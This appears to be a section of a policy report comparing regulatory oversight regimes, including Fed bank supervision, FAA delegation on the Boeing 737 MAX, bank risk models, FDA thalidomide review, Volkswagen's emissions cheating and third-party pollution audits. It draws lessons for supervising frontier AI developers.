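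The Federal Reserve still continuously monitors the eight largest American banks, which together hold $16.7 trillion in assets, through a separate programme. But its *Supervisory Developments* describes several ways the Fed now demands less of large banks. In January 2026 it revised its rating system, which immediately raised the share of large institutions it considers "well managed". In February it began reviewing every open finding about banks' safety, to close or downgrade those that did not fit its new supervisory principles. It has also replaced some large comparisons between banks with smaller ones, and will no longer criticise a bank just for not following best practice.

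The eight largest banks had 121 open findings at the end of 2025, before this review, or about 15 each. In November 2014, the large firms supervised by the New York Fed had about 710, or nearly 60 each. The two groups include different firms, and we can't tell from these figures whether banks improved or supervisors became less demanding.

The Fed is also cutting its Washington supervision division from about 500 staff to 350 by the end of 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025). Barr, who remained on the Fed's board, objected that this capacity had taken nearly a decade to build. According to Fortune, he also warned that weaker supervision would make it harder for examiners to act early.

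Critics also say that supervision is arbitrary, and the study of alternating examiners supports them, since it found that a bank's rating depended partly on whose turn it was to examine it. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* accepts that giving officials discretion is risky and argues that governments should use supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve their aim. But the examiner study also found that leniency was associated with more bank failures, so making examiners consistent by making them all more lenient could lead to more of them.

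The case of Silicon Valley Bank gives some support to Bowman's complaint about process. Several of the 31 findings supervisors made about the bank concerned matters such as information technology, while its losses on bonds grew. In September 2026 Bowman said that early results from a new review of the failure supported changes to how supervisors report their findings (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*).

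However, the 2021 criticism of the bank's deposit tests was also about process, and it concerned the weakness that destroyed the bank. The bank was then profitable, and interest rates were close to zero. In its 2026 review, the Fed looks for findings that "pose no significant probability of significant harm" to a bank's finances. Under that standard, an examiner in 2021 might have struggled to justify the warning.

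In October 2026 Bowman announced that the Fed would reorganise bank supervision into five regions, each with one leader, and would raise the size at which banks face tougher standards (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). A single leader might make decisions faster. But if supervisors keep giving extra attention to about five banks in each area, moving from twelve districts to five regions would reduce the number of such banks from about 60 to 25. Higher thresholds would also repeat part of the government's loosening of bank rules between 2018 and 2023. The Fed's first review found that without that loosening, Silicon Valley Bank would have faced stricter capital and liquidity rules sooner.

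## What happens when regulators rely on the company's own experts?

The Federal Reserve's supervisors mostly judge how well a large bank checks itself. Under delegated oversight, a regulator goes further and lets the company's own employees or models do checks on the regulator's behalf. The company already has the specialists, and hiring its own would be expensive for the regulator. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year to do all its certification work itself.

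An aircraft maker cannot sell a new design in the United States until the FAA certifies it. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees did part of this work for the FAA, checking designs and test results against its rules. An FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them, but Boeing still paid and promoted them.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, says the FAA was supposed to delegate well-understood, low-risk items and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

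### How the 737 MAX's software changed

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down without a command from the pilots.

In the original design, MCAS acted only at high speed, and only when one sensor showed the nose too high and another measured unusually strong acceleration. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped the acceleration condition there and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty nose-angle sensor could now set off MCAS, which could act again seconds after the pilots had corrected it. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

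Boeing had a commercial reason to make MCAS look minor. It was selling the MAX as a plane that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required that training. The table lists the House committee's findings on Boeing's decisions and what the FAA learned of them.

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
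|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that any of the four representatives who knew told the FAA |
| June 2013 | Staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra certification and training; a representative concurred | No evidence that the representative told the FAA |
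| December 2015 | A representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor | The FAA certified the aircraft with MCAS relying on one sensor |
| March 2016 | Managers approved the more powerful MCAS and, hours later, Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The officials who agreed to the removal did not know about the redesign |
| 2016 | A representative raised concerns about MCAS activating repeatedly | The representative did not tell the FAA |

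On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to switch off the stabiliser's motor, but its notice did not mention MCAS. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software.

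On 10 March 2019 another false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The plane crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

### Why the FAA did not know

Many of Boeing's omissions broke no rule. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds, but Boeing had no duty to report that its own pilot had taken more than ten. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA had still significantly misunderstood MCAS. An earlier review by the same office found that the FAA's flight-test staff had known about the redesign, but key certification engineers and the officials who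 decided on pilot training had not.

The representatives also had reasons to keep quiet. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA had already seen signs of this problem. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the two most senior people in its delegated unit would not advocate for the company.

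The rules allowed some of what Boeing withheld, but not all of it. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly to compensate airlines. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022.

Delegation explains only part of the failure. The FAA itself decided to keep the MAX flying after the first crash. Its managers had also overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called this regulatory capture.

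### The 2020 law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the aircraft's controls without a pilot's command, and about later changes to them. The FAA must approve each new representative and give representatives an adviser at the agency whom they can contact directly. Managers who interfere with representatives' work can face penalties. The law also stops the FAA from delegating the certification of new safety-critical features until it has examined the assumptions behind them, including how pilots will react.

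The law dealt with the main omissions in the MCAS case, but it could not quickly change the FAA or Boeing. Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that, two months after it passed, the inspector general still thought "much work remains" on the FAA's certification guidance. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the law found that Boeing had made its representatives more independent, but that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and the order of layoffs.

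The FAA has since taken back more of the work. When it certified the MAX-7, a smaller version, in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, pilots' reactions and other critical areas. Certification took almost a decade, partly because of an overheating problem in the engine's anti-ice system. Boeing (2026) reports that the larger MAX-10 was certified in October.

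### A limit on production

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX-9 in flight, but nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel to repair rivets and closed it without the four bolts that were meant to hold it in place.

The FAA, not Boeing's representatives, had approved that aircraft for delivery. Every new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, the last check before it leaves the factory, and since 2019 the FAA had issued these certificates for the MAX itself, reviewing each aircraft in person. But the bolts belonged behind the cabin wall, where an inspector looking at a finished aircraft could not see them. Using government inspectors instead of the company's for the final check did not help catch a mistake made earlier in production.

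The FAA (2024) grounded 171 aircraft, sent more inspectors to the factory floor and refused to let Boeing expand MAX production until it had fixed its quality problems. This capped production at 38 aircraft a month. Catchpole and Shepardson (2026), in *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*, call the cap unprecedented. The FAA also sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations around that time (Fortune, 2025). If a MAX sells for $50 million, the fines equal about 6 percent of the price of one aircraft. At that price, holding Boeing to 38 a month when it could build 42 would delay $200 million of sales every month.

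Enforcing a production limit also requires less technical knowledge than approving a design. An official can enforce the limit by counting aircraft, whereas judging MCAS required understanding what would happen if a sensor failed, how far the stabiliser would move and how quickly a confused pilot would react. Boeing has to show that it is ready to build more, and if its evidence is unclear, the FAA can leave the limit where it is, so Boeing bears the consequences of the FAA's uncertainty instead of passengers.

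Deciding whether to raise the limit takes expertise, but of a more manageable kind. Officials can look at hours spent on rework, parts shortages and jobs left unfinished when an aircraft moves down the line. The limit does not, however, protect against a bad design. If Boeing had built the original MAX at half the speed, every aircraft would still have had the same software.

It is hard to say how much the limit achieved, because Boeing built fewer than 38 aircraft a month for most of 2024, partly because it slowed the line to improve quality and partly because of a seven-week strike. It didn't reach 38 until around the middle of 2025. The FAA allowed 42 a month in October 2025 and 47 in May 2026, each time after reviewing the production lines. Boeing still had to pass an FAA review before the second increase, although AviationPros describes the first as the end of the cap.

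By late 2026 Boeing's factory seemed to limit 737 production more than the FAA did. Boeing delivered 367 of its 737s in the first nine months of the year, about 41 a month, and said it would need until 2027 to show that it could sustain 47, according to EconoTimes' *Boeing Delays Stable 737 Output at 47 a Month Into 2027* (2026). It plans to reach 52 in the second half of 2027. The company's conduct seems to have changed. It once hoped to build 57 a month at its Renton factory, but its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said in May that this was impossible with its current safety and quality processes.

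The FAA has also restored the delegation it withdrew. It renewed Boeing's general authority in May 2025 for three years. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). After eight months of "comparable production quality findings" from both, the FAA let Boeing issue all of these certificates again from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026). The trial was a sensible way to test delegation, because both groups inspected the output of the same factory. But Boeing's representatives knew the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors, and they may be less careful now that the comparison has ended.

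### Banks that estimate their own risk

Bank regulators have delegated a calculation instead of an inspection. A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' capital. Under the first international rules, agreed in Basel in 1988, a loan to any ordinary company required the same capital, whether the borrower was strong or close to failure. Banks therefore had a reason to choose riskier loans, which paid more interest. The second Basel agreement, of 2004, let banks with their supervisor's approval use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. The riskier the borrower, the more capital the bank needed:

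capital = 8% × risk weight × size of loan

Suppose a bank lends €100 million to companies that have no credit rating. The table shows the capital the bank must hold under the fixed rule and under the 2004 formula, with standard assumptions about the length of the loans and the loss on each default.

| Method | Estimated defaults per year | Risk weight | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Not used | 100% | €8.0 million |
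| Bank's model | 1% | 92% | €7.4 million |
| Bank's model | 0.5% | 70% | €5.6 million |
| Bank's model | 0.25% | 49% | €4.0 million |

If the true default rate is 1 percent and the bank reports 0.5 percent, it needs about a quarter less capital. It could then lend €133 million with the capital that should support €100 million. Its analysts could arrive at the lower rate by choosing a milder historical period or a more flattering statistical method, without falsifying any documents.

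A supervisor would struggle to prove the estimate wrong. If the bank has 200 borrowers, a true default rate of 1 percent means two defaults in an average year, while the bank's estimate implies one. Even if defaults were independent, the bank would see one or none in about four years out of ten. Defaults actually cluster in recessions, so a bad model can look accurate for years.

Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig drew on loan records from Germany's central bank to test whether banks used this freedom. German banks began using the new rules in 2007 but moved their loans onto the models one portfolio at a time, so the researchers could compare loans under both systems at the same bank during the same recession. For loans under the models, actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the banks had estimated. The same bias did not appear in the banks' estimates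 for loans still under the fixed rules, where the estimates did not affect capital requirements.

The banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that their loan officers knew the real risk and that the underreporting was not an honest mistake. Banks that had more to gain from underreporting risk also did it more. The large banks that could afford to build models expanded their lending and took business from smaller ones.

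Matthew Plosser and João Santos studied American loans that several banks had made jointly to the same company. Each bank estimated the risk of the same borrower, so the estimates could not differ because the banks had different customers. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates. Across a whole portfolio, the gap in estimated default rates was as large as one percentage point, enough to raise a bank's main capital ratio by up to a third. Comparing the estimates cannot show which bank was right, but those from banks with less capital also did less to explain the interest the banks charged, so they apparently contained less real information.

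### Floors and common tests

Regulators responded with an output floor, which limits how much a bank can reduce its required capital by using its own models. Under the Basel agreement of 2017, a bank's total risk-weighted assets, including loans, must be at least 72.5 percent of the total under the fixed rules. If the loans in the example were the bank's only assets, its minimum capital would be 72.5 percent of €8 million, or €5.8 million. The bank could still lower its requirement by reporting a default rate of 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent, but reporting 0.25 percent would not lower it further.

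The floor works without anyone having to find the error in a bank's model, but it also affects banks whose models are accurate. A bank whose borrowers default only 0.25 percent of the time must hold capital as if they were riskier. This gives the bank some reason to make riskier loans, as the 1988 rules did. The EU began phasing in the floor at 50 percent in 2025, with the full 72.5 percent due in 2030.

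Stress tests apply the same assumptions to every bank instead of relying on each bank's own. In 2009 the Federal Reserve assessed how the 19 largest American banks would cope with the same severe recession, and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in capital in total. The Fed now estimates banks' losses with its own models, so a bank cannot improve its result by adjusting the bank's models. The Fed still depends on the banks for loan data, and it needs economists who can build the models.

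A common test can also go out of date. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the giant American mortgage companies, published its stress test in full and then left the model unchanged for years. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found that the model badly underestimated mortgage defaults. The government had to rescue both companies in 2008. In October 2025 the Fed also proposed to publish its stress test models. Publication would let outsiders find mistakes but would also help banks choose investments whose risks the models miss.

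### When delegation works

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, and in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death in roughly 90 million flights. Better engines, pilot training and air traffic control account for much of this record, so it does not measure what delegation contributed. It also excludes the Lion Air crash, because that was a foreign airline. Still, it shows that delegation on this scale need not soon lead to disaster.

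Relying on the manufacturer's experts usually works in aviation, partly because a crash is disastrous for the manufacturer as well as for the passengers. The MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion. A bank's managers, by contrast, gain from a low risk estimate immediately, while the losses may come after they have left or fall on taxpayers. The German evidence suggests that otherwise reliable analysts can become biased when their estimates determine how much capital the bank must hold. Boeing's representatives came under similar pressure over MCAS, because describing it honestly could have cost the company money on every aircraft it sold.

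Delegation is also safer when the regulator can check the results soon and often. Factories produce small defects all the time, so the FAA could compare Boeing's inspections with its own every week. It had no similar record of results for MCAS, which had flown with passengers for only 17 months before the first crash. AI companies' safety evaluations of rare and severe failures are hard to check for the same reason.

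A regulator that relies on the company's own experts has to hear about problems from them. At Boeing, representatives noticed the reliance on one sensor and the danger of repeated activation. They had enough expertise, but they raised their concerns with the company and not the FAA. The 2020 law's duty to disclose and its provision for contact between representatives and the FAA address this more directly than hiring more inspectors would.

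Finally, the regulator needs enough experts of its own to decide which work to delegate and which to keep. To follow its rule of keeping anything new or critical, the FAA had to recognise that MCAS was both, but Boeing described it as an addition to an old system. In November 2011, more than five years before the FAA certified the MAX, the Transportation Department's inspector general warned that the agency had not adequately trained its engineers to oversee delegation.

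## Can companies be made to prove their claims, or outsiders test them?

The FAA had to understand Boeing's flight-control software to judge which checks it could safely delegate. A regulator needs less knowledge if the company has to prove that its product is safe before selling it. Officials then have to recognise weak evidence, which is usually easier than finding the flaw themselves. They can also have outsiders test the product. American regulators kept thalidomide off the market by demanding evidence, and they caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests by using outside tests and the power to refuse approval.

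### Sixty days to object

Under pre-market approval, a company may not sell a product until it has satisfied the regulator. Aircraft certification works this way, and so has American drug law since 1938. In 1960, however, the FDA had only sixty days to object after a company submitted evidence that its drug was safe, and if the agency missed the deadline, the company could start selling. Seven full-time and four part-time employees reviewed all the applications, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026).

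Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined them that August. In September her supervisors gave her an application from the William S. Merrell Company to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Kelsey recalled in *Autobiographical Reflections* that they chose it for a newcomer because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review.

Kelsey and two colleagues found problems. The chemist, who could read German, noticed mistakes in Merrell's translations of the German research. The pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorbed the drug poorly, which might be why large doses did them no harm. Kelsey had about thirty doctors' reports, and many read more like testimonials than studies. "This couldn't be the perfect drug with no risk," she remembered thinking, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects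 catastrophe*.

Kelsey could not show that thalidomide was dangerous, but she did not have to. She could declare the application incomplete, provided she listed what was missing, and Merrell then had to resubmit it and wait again.

In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for long periods. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, already knew about the letter but had not mentioned it in several phone calls. The FDA asked for more proof of safety. In May Kelsey wrote to Murray that Merrell had not been forthright about the nerve damage, and he found her letter slightly libellous.

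The nerve damage made Kelsey think about pregnancy. If a few months of the drug could injure an adult, it might also harm a fetus exposed to it for up to nine months. Doctors had recently learned that newborns could not break down some drugs the way adults did, and Kelsey had once studied the effects of quinine on embryos. Merrell had tested thalidomide only in late pregnancy. It offered to add a warning to the label but was unwilling to do a longer study.

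Merrell's staff telephoned Kelsey as often as three times a week and went to see her superiors (Warsh 2018). They wanted to start selling before Christmas, the best season for sedatives, and were about to miss it for the second time. In September 1961 the company brought its own medical investigators to a conference with the FDA. Kelsey remembered that the investigators stopped criticizing the agency when someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, because nobody had the data.

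On 30 November Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide over a possible link to birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application on 8 March 1962. The drug harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA found about 17 cases in the United States, and in roughly half of them the mother had obtained the drug abroad.

The other American cases happened because the law controlled sales much more tightly than trials. Merrell had given the FDA the names of 30 or 40 doctors who were testing thalidomide. In April 1962 the FDA learned that more than 1,000 doctors had received it, and inspectors had to visit them all to collect the remaining pills. The FDA found out only later that Merrell had told some of the doctors not to bother much with records.

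Kelsey's refusal also depended partly on timing. Merrell had agreed to put warnings about pregnancy and nerve damage on the label, and the FDA had indicated it wanted case histories of women who had taken the drug throughout pregnancy. If Merrell had found a few reassuring histories before the news arrived from Germany, it might have won approval.

### What changed in 1962

Congress had argued over drug reform for years before the thalidomide story ended the dispute and led it to pass the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously that autumn. The table compares the old rules with the amendments and the regulations that followed in 1963.

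| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What if the FDA did not reply? | The company could sell the drug after 60 days | The company had to wait for approval |
| What did the company have to show? | Safety | Safety and effectiveness, using well-controlled trials |
| What did it owe the FDA before testing on people? | Very little | Chemistry, animal results, a trial plan and the investigators' names |
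| What if a trial revealed an alarming side effect? | The FDA might not hear until the company applied | The company had to report it immediately |
| Did patients have to know the drug was experimental? | No | Doctors had to obtain consent in most cases |

Companies still produced the evidence, so they could falsify it. In 1960 the FDA approved another Merrell drug, the cholesterol treatment MER/29, based on animal results that Merrell had doctored. The drug caused cataracts. The FDA discovered the fraud in 1962, after the husband of a former Merrell laboratory technician mentioned her experience to an FDA inspector in his carpool.

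Kelsey later ran a unit that checked for this kind of fraud. Its staff visited doctors who had tested new drugs and compared their records with what the companies had submitted. They found serious discrepancies and some invented data, and the FDA could bar those doctors from future trials. So even a regulator that makes companies prove their claims has to check some of the evidence itself.

### What delay costs patients

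The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had done more harm than good. Companies introduced an average of about 41 new drugs a year before the amendments and about 16 a year afterwards. He found little evidence that the decline was mostly in useless drugs. He estimated that the law cost patients as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines would have.

The dispute depends on whether extra testing prevents more deaths than the delay causes. Suppose ten new drugs reach the FDA. Nine would each save 100 lives a year, and one would kill 2,000 people before doctors noticed. If an extra year of testing exposes the dangerous drug, it prevents 2,000 deaths, but 900 people die waiting for the other nine drugs. If each good drug would save 300 lives a year, 2,700 people die waiting, and the testing still prevents only 2,000 deaths. The public can see the victims of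 a bad drug, but people who die waiting for a good one rarely know that it exists. Officials therefore have more reason to fear approving too many drugs than too few.

Later research supports part of Peltzman's case. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness until the 1970s. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain, so something other than American law was making drugs harder to discover in both countries. If the American figure would have fallen as much as Britain's without the amendments, they roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug.

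Peltzman seems to have underestimated how many useless drugs there were. The 1962 law also made the FDA review the effectiveness of drugs it had approved since 1938. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Patients who stopped buying these products saved money, and some presumably switched to treatments that worked.

The fees that drug companies have paid since 1992 were meant to reduce the delay without lowering the standard. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews that resulted from the fees had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had cut at most 56,000 years from patients' lives. These estimates are a strong argument for funding more reviewers, but they leave open whether the industry should provide the money.

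Company fees now cover about two thirds of the cost of the FDA's work on medicines for people, so critics argue that the agency can hardly afford to lose them when it negotiates review deadlines with the companies. However, a company owes the fee when it applies, whatever the FDA decides, and a drug no longer goes on sale just because the FDA misses a deadline. Congress could keep the extra reviewers and end the dependence on fees by paying the reviewers from general taxation, but it would then have to protect that money in every annual budget.

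### A car that recognised its test

Before selling cars in the United States, carmakers must also obtain a certificate from the EPA for each group of similar vehicles every model year, and they apply with their own test results. Volkswagen cheated on the test. In a statement of facts agreed with the Justice Department, it admitted that its engineers had realised by about 2006 that they could not build a diesel car that would attract enough buyers and also meet new American limits on nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog.

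In the official test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software looked for signs of this, such as wheels turning while the steering wheel stayed still, and monitored the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When the readings matched a test, the car ran its pollution controls fully. On the road it cut them back and emitted up to 40 times the legal limit, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* from the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's emissions regulator.

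The regulators asked how the cars worked. In March 2007, Volkswagen staff described the emissions system to both agencies in detail but left out the cheating software, according to *Information*, a court document in the case against one of the engineers. The EPA also tested cars in its own laboratory, but mostly with the same published test, so the software could cheat there too. The EPA already required road measurements for heavy trucks.

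The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid for the tests that exposed Volkswagen. It knew that European diesels polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, and it hoped to show European legislators that the diesels sold in America, including Volkswagen's, were cleaner. In late 2012 it asked for proposals, and it gave a small team at West Virginia University about $69,000 to test three cars, according to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

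The team put a portable gas analyser in each car and drove five routes in California, including motorways, city centres and a mountain road. They also tested two of the cars in CARB's laboratory, where they compared the portable analyser with the fixed equipment. The table shows the results from *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), which did not name the manufacturers.

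| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road |

The BMW showed that a diesel could meet the limit in ordinary traffic. The team also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit, but stayed below it on some flat stretches at a steady speed. Cold engines normally pollute more, but they could not explain the high readings because the team started every road test with a warm engine. Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars.

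### Why Volkswagen admitted it

The university team presented its results in March 2014, and Volkswagen did not confess for another 17 months. It blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled cars to update their software. CARB tested the updated cars the following May and found they still polluted too much. Its engineers checked each of Volkswagen's explanations, and none accounted for the results.

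The two agencies then made clear that they would not certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company could explain the emissions. According to the EPA's notice of violation, Volkswagen admitted to the software only after that, on 3 September 2015. The threat was serious because certificates last for one model year, so Volkswagen could not sell its new diesels while it argued over the old ones, even if the argument lasted years. The East India Company had faced similar pressure whenever its charter expired.

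The regulators needed both the road tests and the power to refuse approval. They had approved Volkswagen's diesels every year since the 2009 models because the company's evidence looked good, and without the road tests they had no reason to stop. But Volkswagen had responded to the road tests alone with only excuses and a useless recall. The threat to refuse approval for the 2016 models may not have been the only reason for the confession, because a Volkswagen employee also told CARB about the software on 19 August, against his supervisors' instructions.

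Volkswagen later pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties over about 590,000 American vehicles, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The company had cheated for years despite the risk of large penalties because it thought detection unlikely. The EPA had already sued it over similar devices in 1974 and settled for $120,000.

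A week after announcing the violations, the EPA said it would start screening cars for such devices, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. CARB (2015) reported testing an Audi and a larger Volkswagen with a new screening method as well as the standard test. By 2 November the agencies had found illegal software in Volkswagen's 3-litre diesels too. This took less than two months because they now knew what to look for and the cars' software could no longer predict the test.

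The university team kept testing. Besch, Chalagalla and Carder reported in *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-duty Diesel Passenger Cars* that some 2015 Jeeps emitted 4 to 8 times the limit in town and country driving, and that Ram pickup trucks reached about 25 times the limit on the motorway. Road tests like these can identify a suspicious car, but investigators still have to examine the software to find out whether the company cheated.

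### Auditors the company cannot choose

Governments often leave testing to private auditors whom the company hires, as Facebook hired its privacy assessors. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test a way to remove the incentive to hide bad news (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

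Gujarat already required heavily polluting factories to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and measured their air and water pollution. A factory typically paid its auditor about 24,000 rupees ($480), less than the cost of a proper set of measurements. Some auditors had evidently skipped some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

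- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the factory.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

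The researchers also sent engineers to factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7 percent of these factories exceeded the limit for dust and soot from boilers, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that they picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

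The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Some audit firms inspected factories under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from how the system treated auditors rather than from a better choice of firms.

Average pollution from factories under the new system also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Almost all of the drop came from the dirtiest factories. The number of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because of how the regulator used its powers. It often threatened to close factories that exceeded the limit more than tenfold, or cut off their electricity, but it seldom did either to factories only slightly over the limit, so they had little reason to fear an honest audit.

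The size of the pollution effect is uncertain. A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of it, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues cap the most extreme readings. They tested the four changes as a package, so they could not fully separate each one's effect. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. The researchers warn that the benefits could shrink if the engineers who recheck the work begin to collude with the auditors.

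### Employees who know where to look

Independent testers can measure what a product does, but not what the company knew about it. Employees can often tell investigators what the company knew, and they can also tell them which product to test. At Volkswagen, many people knew about the software that cheated emissions tests for years before one of them told a regulator.

Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai in South Korea, gave the US car-safety regulator internal documents in 2016. He said the company had been too slow to recall cars whose engines could seize on the road. The regulator could have learned from accident reports that the engines were failing, but it needed evidence from inside the company to judge whether Hyundai had delayed the recalls. In 2020 Hyundai and its affiliate Kia agreed to penalties of up to $210 million over late recalls of 1.6 million vehicles, without admitting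 they had broken the law.

Hyundai had dismissed Kim for leaking its information, and a South Korean government agency told the company to take him back. In 2021 the American regulator paid him more than $24 million under a law Congress passed shortly after the Volkswagen scandal. Under that law, an employee who reports a serious safety violation can receive 10 to 30 percent of the penalties the government collects, if those penalties exceed $1 million. A reward this large can make up for a lost career, but Kim had to wait five years for it. Protection from dismissal matters more to people whose reports never lead to a fine.

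A regulator still has to check what an employee tells it, because one person may know only some of the facts or have a grudge against the company. But checking a tip usually takes much less work than finding the problem without one. Kim gave officials a particular engine and a set of documents to examine, and the FDA could go straight to the animal records once it heard about MER/29.

### What to test and what to accept

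All these methods require someone to decide what to test and what result is good enough. The West Virginia team did not need to understand Volkswagen's software, but only because the law already set a limit for nitrogen oxides and engineers knew how to measure them. The Gujarat auditors also had a legal limit for each pollutant. Governments that want to test AI models before release have few such limits for the most serious risks.

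The wrong test can be worse than none because it offers false reassurance. Thalidomide causes birth defects in rabbits but rarely in rats or mice. If the FDA had required Merrell to test the drug on pregnant rats in 1960, it might have passed, and Kelsey would have found it harder to keep refusing approval.

Even with the right test, there may be no single correct standard for passing it. The FDA usually accepts about a 2.5 percent chance that a trial will make a useless drug look effective. In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated what that chance should be if the aim were to do patients the least harm overall. Their answer was about 25 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and between 1 and 2 percent for prostate cancer, which usually progresses more slowly. The right standard depends on how much harm the disease does while patients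 wait for a drug, which a drug trial does not measure.

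## How wide is the gap between governments and frontier AI developers?

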